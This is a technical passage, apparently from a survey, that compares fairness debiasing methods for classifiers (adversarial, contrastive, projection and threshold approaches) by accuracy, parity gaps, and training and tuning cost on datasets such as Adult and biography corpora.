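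The objection applies more to the goal of equality than to thresholding. When Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary for equalised odds on the Adult census data, the true positive rates became equal almost entirely because the model correctly identified fewer high-earning men. With separate thresholds, the engineer can at least easily calculate the effect on each group before anyone uses the model, and can choose a floor or a permitted gap instead of equality. A permitted gap can also reduce or remove the need for randomisation, which gives different decisions to people in the same group with the same score.

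Hardt and colleagues' argument about incentives is another possible reply, since a lender that loses money under equalised odds has a reason to improve its predictions. The argument is less convincing for cancer screening, where patients with missed cancers would be harmed until the classifier improved.

### Adversarial training on the Adult data

Recent tests of adversarial training on tabular records often use the Adult income data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, used it to test a method of their own, a penalty added to the training loss. With $p$ and $q$ for the distributions of the model's predictions in the two groups, the penalty is

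$$D(p,q)=-\log\frac{\left(\int p(x)\,q(x)\,dx\right)^2}{\int p(x)^2dx\,\int q(x)^2dx}$$

The penalty is zero if the distributions are the same. If a model predicted a high income for 20 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men, the fraction would be 0.56²/(0.68 × 0.52) = 0.89 and the penalty would be 0.12. The method needs no discriminator, because it computes the penalty directly from the predictions in each batch.

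The table shows averages over ten runs, with gender as the protected attribute.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on the difference in average prediction | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
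| Separate thresholds | 80.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

The adversarial model lost four points of accuracy and was on average no fairer than the plain one. Its parity gap also varied greatly between runs, which fits the instability other researchers have found.

Zhao and Gordon's adversary did much better on this dataset, reducing the parity gap from 18.9 points to 3.2 at an accuracy of 83.4 per cent, close to the result of the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty. The two experiments may have prepared the data differently, but the 13-point difference between the adversaries' parity gaps suggests that Liu and colleagues tuned theirs badly, not that they reached the limit of adversarial training.

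The accuracy for separate thresholds also looks too low. High-income men make up about 21 per cent of the people in the Adult data. If the plain network's TPR gap of 8.4 points favours men, as in other tests, the engineer could close it by randomly rejecting some of the men the network had accepted. That would lower accuracy by less than two points rather than five. The implementation may have equalised the false positive rates too, which would lower accuracy further.

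The penalty on average predictions almost removed the parity gap but more than doubled the TPR gap. Parikh and colleagues found the same conflict on this dataset when they hid the group completely. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also targets demographic parity, but it narrowed both gaps. Its formula doesn't require equal true positive rates, so this result may not carry over to other data.

### Contrastive training on tabular records

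Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, used a contrastive loss to limit how much a representation reveals about the group. With $X$ for a person's features, $A$ for the group and $Z$ for the representation, their method relies on the identity

$$I(Z;A)=I(Z;X)-I(Z;X\mid A)$$

$I(Z;A)$ is the information that the representation $Z$ keeps about the group $A$. To reduce it, training limits the total information in the representation, while a contrastive loss preserves the information that distinguishes people within the same group. Gupta and colleagues prove that a low $I(Z;A)$ limits the parity gap of every classifier that uses the representation, including classifiers more powerful than any used in training.

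Adversarial training offers no such guarantee. An adversary that trains for a few steps may not detect a feature that is 0.001 for women and −0.001 for men, but routine rescaling of the features to equal variance changes those values to about 1 and −1. Gupta and colleagues found this kind of hidden bias in practice. After rescaling, some of the adversarial representations led to larger parity gaps than a network trained without debiasing.

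They scored each method by the area its frontier covers, which can be at most 1. On Adult, their contrastive method scored 0.307, and three adversarial methods scored 0.155, 0.144 and 0.087. They were testing their own method, but they searched each competitor's settings over the ranges its inventors had used.

*FairContrast* also reports a test run by the method's inventors. On Adult, the loss pulls the representation of each high-earning man towards that of a high-earning woman, and everyone else's towards that of a person of the same class and gender. The table compares the method with a plain network and with *adversarial forgetting*, which scored 0.087 in the earlier comparison. Accuracy is the average over five runs, and the parity gap is the largest of the five.

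| Dataset (protected attribute) | Plain: accuracy | Parity gap | Adversarial: accuracy | Parity gap | Contrastive: accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (gender) | 84.5 | 18.6 | 84.1 | 16.4 | 84.4 | 2.6 |
| German credit (age) | 78.5 | 31.3 | 68.0 | 9.6 | 78.0 | 1.0 |
| Heritage Health (age) | 84.6 | 64.7 | 81.7 | 57.3 | 84.3 | 41.4 |

The contrastive method greatly reduced the gap on the first two datasets and lost at most half a point of accuracy. The German credit data cover only 1,000 people. Many of the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test set has 200 people. If so, changing one decision would shift one group's rate by more than half a point.

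The result on Adult is harder to explain. Pairing high-earning men with high-earning women should make the true positive rates more equal, but equal true positive rates do not remove the parity gap. If a model had a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent for both genders, its parity gap would still be 0.55 × 19.7 ≈ 11 points, because the share of high earners is 19.7 points larger among men than among women. The paper does not report true positive rates, which could show how the model reached 2.6.

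Its theoretical explanation contains an error. For a pair with representations $Z$ and $Z^+$ and the class label $Y$, the paper derives

$$I(Z;Z^+)=I(Z;Y)+(1-\pi)\,I(Z;A\mid Y)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of pairs that cross groups. Training increases the left side, so by this equation it rewards the encoder for keeping group information within each class. That makes sense, since gender helps to match women with women. But the paper's theorem gives the last term a minus sign and concludes that training removes this information. The measured gaps could still be correct, but the theorem does not account for them.

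The comparison also depends on which model is chosen to represent each method. In the same table, the method of Gupta and colleagues has a parity gap of 16.0 points on Adult, hardly better than the plain network, but its frontier in their own paper extends to much smaller gaps.

### Rankings across 44 datasets

A method that works on Adult may fail on other datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled 44 tabular datasets into a collection called FairGround. They paired the datasets with different protected attributes, such as age, gender or both, to make 136 test cases. On each case they ran seven existing debiasing methods and an ordinary logistic regression with five random seeds, producing 5,440 models in total. None of the seven was a new method of their own, so this test is more neutral than those in the two contrastive papers or the one on the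 Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

No method consistently ranked first. Adversarial debiasing and *learned fair representations*, which recodes the data before training, were among the methods that tended to rank well. However, adversarial debiasing often lost much of its predictive performance as it gained fairness, and learned fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, learned fair representations reached high fairness only with a steep loss of accuracy. Many of the interventions changed a score by no more than 0.01 compared with logistic regression.

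Simson and colleagues also tried to predict how well each method would do on a dataset from the dataset's properties. For all the methods, one important property was how easily the other columns reveal the protected attribute. For adversarial debiasing, the share of columns with yes-or-no values or whole numbers mattered more.

The total of 5,440 models allows only one setting per method in each test case, so the rankings compare single points instead of accuracy-fairness frontiers. The underlying models also differed, because separate thresholds adjusted the scores of a logistic regression while adversarial debiasing trained its own model. Cruz and Hardt designed unprocessing to remove this kind of difference, but none of these studies applied it to adversarial or contrastive training.

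## Why training cost differs

When no debiasing method is consistently the fairest or most accurate, training cost matters more to the choice between them. The total cost of a method is

$$\text{settings tried}\times\text{random seeds}\times\text{epochs per run}\times\text{time per epoch}$$

where an *epoch* is one pass through the training data. Published timings usually cover one finished run, so they leave out the first two factors.

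### The measured times

Shen and colleagues (2021) measured the GPU time each method needed to reach its reported result and averaged it over ten runs. The table gives these average times relative to the plain model's.

| Method | Tweets | Hate speech | Biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial (three discriminators) | 6.5 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Contrastive, joint | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
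| Contrastive, pipelined | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Joint contrastive training was three to five times faster than the adversarial ensemble, and the pipelined version was faster than ordinary training on every dataset. Shen and colleagues did not time iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The usual code for INLP fits its classifiers on the CPU, so GPU time would have left out most of its computation.

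Training stopped early once a model had gone five checks without improving, so the training times depend on both how many epochs a method needs and how long each epoch takes. The times also apply only to the settings used. The ensemble became much fairer after it was later retuned for fairlib, and the better settings may take more or less time to train.

### Counting one training step

Counting multiplications shows how much of the difference comes from the methods themselves. In the forward pass, a network does one multiplication per weight for each example. Backpropagation adds up to two more, one to compute the weight's gradient and one to pass the gradient to the layer below. The first layer doesn't need to pass a gradient down, because the encoder below it is frozen.

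The main model turns each tweet's 2,304 stored features into 300 values, then another 300, then two scores. It has about 780,000 weights and needs 1.65 million multiplications per tweet. The discriminators that Han and colleagues used in 2021 have about 143,000 weights each. Three of them have 430,000 weights in total and need 1.29 million multiplications per tweet. The penalty that keeps them different adds 0.59 million. An adversarial step therefore takes about 2.1 times as much arithmetic as a plain one, far below the measured ratio of 6.5.

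Contrastive training compares every example in a batch with every other, which adds computation but no weights. For a batch of 1,024 and representations of 300 features, the comparisons take 1,024 × 1,024 × 300 ≈ 315 million multiplications. Backpropagation takes about twice that number, which brings the total to 944 million. The main model needs 1.69 billion for the same batch, so the comparisons add 56 per cent. The two contrastive losses can share one table of similarities; computing it twice would double the overhead. The overhead per example grows in proportion to the batch size, and at 2,048 the comparisons would take more computation than the main model.

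For the loss that Shen and colleagues use, most of this work is avoidable. The denominators of the two contrastive losses cancel, so training needs only each anchor's average similarity to its class and to its group. If $S$ is the sum of the representations in a class of $n$ examples, the anchor's average similarity to the others is

$$\frac{h_i\cdot S-1}{n-1}$$

because a representation of length 1 has a similarity of 1 with itself. Computing this for every class and group takes about 0.6 million multiplications per batch instead of 315 million in the forward pass. The shortcut fails if the two losses have different weights, since the denominators then no longer cancel.

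The next table extends the count to the other datasets, assuming the same discriminators and a batch size of 1,024 throughout, although Shen and colleagues tuned the batch size for each method.

| Dataset | Stored features | Adversarial: counted | Measured | Joint contrastive: counted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2,304 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Hate speech | 400 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
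| Biographies | 768 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Images | 2,048 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The close match for contrastive training on the tweets is probably a coincidence, because the counts do not match the ratios elsewhere. The discriminators are larger than the main model on the biographies and much smaller than it on the tweets, so the counts imply a higher adversarial ratio on the biographies. The actual ratio on the biographies is less than half the ratio on the tweets.

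### Epochs, updates and overhead

Part of the gap on the tweets probably comes from extra updates to the discriminators. In the 2021 experiment, Han and colleagues trained the main model for 60 epochs and each discriminator for 100. If training alternates between them, every discriminator update requires a forward pass through the main model, and every main model update requires a pass through the discriminators. The total is then about 4.0 times the arithmetic of 60 epochs of ordinary training. This explanation assumes that Shen and colleagues used a similar schedule.

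Slow convergence could account for the rest. Han and colleagues gave the discriminators a learning rate of 0.000003, a tenth of the main model's. A low rate makes adversarial training more stable, but the discriminators need many updates to adjust to each change in the encoder. Early stopping can prolong training further, because an unstable model's scores fluctuate and a late improvement restarts the count of five checks.

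The way GPUs run small networks may also explain the difference in training time. One epoch of plain training on the tweets takes about 165 billion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in a fraction of a second. With networks this small, much of the time goes into starting each operation and moving data. The main model has three layers, and the three discriminators add nine more. If every layer took equally long, an adversarial step would take four times as long as a plain one, before any extra updates. Contrastive training adds only a few large matrix operations, which suit a GPU well.

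*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (2023) compares training times for graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network from their own features and those of their neighbours. Every method trained for exactly 200 epochs, so the differences in training time reflect time per epoch. For one common type of graph neural network, adversarial debiasing lengthened training by 89 per cent, while adding a fairness penalty to the loss lengthened it by 6 per cent. The adversarial increase is a ratio of 1.9, close to the ratio of 2.1 counted for the tweets. The models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result makes it more plausible that much of the measured ratio of 6.5 comes from extra updates and epochs.

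The number of epochs can also affect training time more than the time per step does. *FairBatch* (2020) reports wall-clock times for methods built on logistic regression. Its own method takes 1.5 times as long per batch as plain training. But on the COMPAS data it finished in 3.0 seconds, compared with 6.1 for the plain model, so it must have processed about a third as many batches. On the Adult data it took twice as long as the plain model. Adversarial debiasing took 0.7 to 1.4 times as long as plain training on the three datasets tested. AdaFair, which trains a long sequence of classifiers, took 34 to 52 times as long.

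Fewer steps probably also explain why joint contrastive training took only 0.9 times as long as plain training on the biographies and images. Its steps involve more arithmetic, so it must have stopped after fewer epochs or used larger batches, which need fewer steps per epoch. This explanation applies even more strongly to the pipelined version, whose encoder training does almost the same work per step. On the biographies, the pipelined version's speed is no advantage because its classifier was too inaccurate to be useful.

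### Projection on stored features

INLP starts after the main model has finished training. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues computed BERT's 768 features once for each of 255,710 training examples and fitted 300 linear classifiers to them. The stored features take up about 0.8 gigabytes. Each classifier trains on biographies from only one profession, about 9,100 on average, and one pass through them takes 14 million multiplications. If each classifier needed 100 passes, all 300 would take about 420 billion multiplications, as many as two epochs of training the small network on the same features.

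The projections can take much more computation than the classifiers. Removing one direction from every biography takes about 0.4 billion multiplications per round, or 118 billion in total. But rounding errors build up over many rounds, so Ravfogel and colleagues recompute the whole projection each time and apply it to the original features. Multiplying every biography by a 768 × 768 matrix takes 151 billion multiplications, and 300 rounds take 45 trillion, about as many as 230 epochs of the small network. Projecting only the biographies from the profession that the next round uses would cut the total to 1/28.

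Even the slower version takes much less computation than running BERT. About 85 million of BERT's weights act on every word or word fragment. If a biography has 100 of these, one forward pass takes 8.5 billion multiplications, and encoding the whole training set takes about 2,200 trillion. INLP's 45 trillion would add 2 per cent. Mean projection and LEACE involve no rounds, and adjusting thresholds requires only the model's scores.

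Erasure may also need less data than retraining. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin and colleagues got similar results from INLP and LEACE when they fitted them on the full training set and on 20 per cent of it. They trained the other debiasing methods on the full set.

None of the three approaches has to slow down the finished classifier. The discriminators and contrastive losses are used only in training, and INLP's projection $P$ can be merged into the final layer's weights $W$, since $W(Px) = (WP)x$.

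### Training the whole encoder

The ratios given so far for adversarial and contrastive training apply to training a few small layers on top of a frozen encoder. They change when training also updates the encoder, as Chi and colleagues did with BERT. A training step then takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, or 25 billion multiplications for a biography of 100 word pieces.

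Three discriminators that take BERT's 768 features as input together have about 790,000 weights, less than 1 per cent of BERT's 110 million. They do an even smaller share of the arithmetic, around 0.01 per cent, because BERT processes every word piece while the discriminators process one vector per text. An adversarial epoch with gradient reversal, which updates all the weights in a single pass, should therefore take about as long as a plain one.

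Separate discriminator updates take more computation because each needs BERT's features for the current batch. One extra forward pass per encoder update would increase computation by a third. With 100 discriminator epochs for every 60 encoder epochs, the increase would be 56 per cent. Storing the features could reduce this, but only while the encoder stays fixed. Instability could still slow adversarial training by requiring more epochs or causing runs to fail.

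In contrastive training, comparing the pairs adds a negligible amount of computation. For a batch of 256 texts and 256 altered copies, the similarities need about 0.6 billion multiplications, including backpropagation, compared with about 13,000 billion for BERT itself. The copies add far more. The method by Chi and colleagues encodes each text along with an altered version, which roughly doubles the computation. Producing the copies adds to this, because translating a text into German and back requires two runs of a translation model, and inserting or replacing words requires another language model. However, the engineer can produce the copies once before training and reuse them.

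Contrastive training also makes it harder to limit memory use. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer for every text in the batch, so memory use grows with the batch size. Ordinary training can split a large batch into small parts and add up their gradients, because each text's cross-entropy is independent of the others. This also works for an adversarial loss, except for the penalty on similar discriminators. A contrastive loss compares the texts in a batch with each other, so processing the parts separately would leave out most of the comparisons.

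Chi and colleagues used batches of up to 256, with *gradient caching* to stay within the memory limit. The program encodes the batch in small parts and keeps only the final representations. It computes the contrastive loss and its gradient for each representation, then encodes each part again and backpropagates the stored gradients through BERT. This gives the same result as processing one large batch, but the second forward pass raises the arithmetic by a third. Together with the altered copies, it makes an epoch take about 2.7 times as much computation as in plain training.

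The ranking by training cost in the 2021 comparison may therefore reverse when the whole encoder is trained. By this count, an adversarial epoch takes 1.0 to 1.6 times as much computation as a plain one, and a contrastive epoch with copies and caching takes 2.7 times as much. The loss by Shen and colleagues needs no copies, and without caching it would add almost no computation. These figures are estimates of arithmetic rather than measured times, and they leave out differences in the number of epochs. Chi and colleagues allowed up to 25 epochs for the contrastive stage on the biographies and up to 15 on the toxic comments.

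INLP, a projection-based method, needs one ordinary training run of the encoder and little computation after that. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) also separates projection-based methods from training-based ones in its analysis of nine methods for debiasing language models. In *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), training a plain model on one A100 GPU took 4 hours for a set of tweets and 24 hours for the Jigsaw comments. The debiasing methods that retrain the model all took longer. A method that only rescales the finished model's attention, which controls how much each word influences the others, added almost no time.

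### The cost of tuning

Researchers rarely train a method only once. To draw a trade-off curve for an adversarial or contrastive method, they need a new run for every setting. If a curve has 20 points, the 2021 timings imply that the adversarial ensemble would cost as much as 130 plain runs on the tweets, and joint contrastive training as much as 30. On the Jigsaw comments, 20 retrained models would take at least 20 days on the GPU used in *Should We Attend More or Less?*

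A single INLP run covers the whole accuracy-fairness curve. After 300 rounds, the engineer has the projections for every number of rounds from 1 to 300 and only has to refit the final layer at each point of interest. Chi and colleagues tested 20, 50, 100, 300 and 400 rounds on the biographies, and one run of 400 rounds includes all five. The saving is smaller in practice because INLP's results depend on the random seed and the starting encoder. Trying several versions of the encoder means saving them during training or training it again.

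Each additional setting to tune multiplies the number of training runs. For the contrastive methods, Chi and colleagues searched over 64 combinations of temperature, batch size and method of altering a text. The one-stage version has another setting with four values, so a full search covers 256 combinations. They ran these searches before varying the trade-off setting and repeating each experiment with five seeds. For the diverse ensemble, they tried only 16 combinations of penalty weight and adversarial weight. The contrastive methods therefore had a much larger search, and each epoch also took more computation.

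Tuning settings one at a time takes fewer training runs than trying every combination. For two settings with ten values each, it takes 20 runs instead of 100. Han and colleagues tuned the adversarial weight first and then the penalty weight. They found that the penalty weight could be tuned safely with the other settings fixed, but tuning settings separately can miss values that work well only in combination.

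Kuzmin and colleagues tried seven values for the weight of a single discriminator. For the diverse ensemble, they tuned two weights jointly over the same values, for up to 49 combinations. INLP had two yes-or-no settings, for four combinations. In total, their experiments took 119 GPU hours for distinguishing nurses from surgeons with BERT and 339 GPU hours for the dialect tweets with a similar model.

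*Different Horses for Different Courses* (2025) finds that most debiasing methods can achieve comparable results if researchers are free to optimise their settings. A comparison should therefore give each method the same computing time, not the same number of settings. Going by the 2021 timings on the tweets, the time needed for 130 plain runs would be enough to try 20 settings of the adversarial ensemble or 87 of joint contrastive training. After trying 20 settings of each, researchers could use the time left for the contrastive method to search more finely or repeat its runs with more seeds.

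The 2026 vision benchmark by Tan and colleagues took about 100 A100 GPU hours for each combination of method and dataset. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025), which retested a method for making a model of medical images and text fairer, used a total of about 990 A100 GPU hours. That corresponds to about 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity and an estimated 80 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Evaluating all the finished models on one of the datasets accounted for only half an hour of the GPU time.

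De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025) measured energy use directly in *Examining the Impact of Bias Mitigation Algorithms on the Sustainability of ML-enabled Systems*. They compared six debiasing methods with plain training on four tabular datasets, using four kinds of classifier and 30 repetitions, or 3,360 runs in total. They warmed up the processor for five minutes beforehand and paused for a minute between runs to keep its temperature from distorting the results. Debiasing generally increased training time and the size of the stored model.

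The fairest method, *exponentiated gradient reduction*, was also among the most energy-intensive. It turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems with different weights on the examples, so it trains a classifier many times. *Grid search reduction*, which trains a classifier for each point on a grid of such weights, used a lot of energy for the same reason and sometimes made the results less fair. The benchmark includes neither adversarial nor contrastive training. De Martino and colleagues also left out post-processing, reasoning that it does not affect the training costs they measured. That is true of adjusting thresholds, but INLP still has to fit its classifiers and a new final layer.
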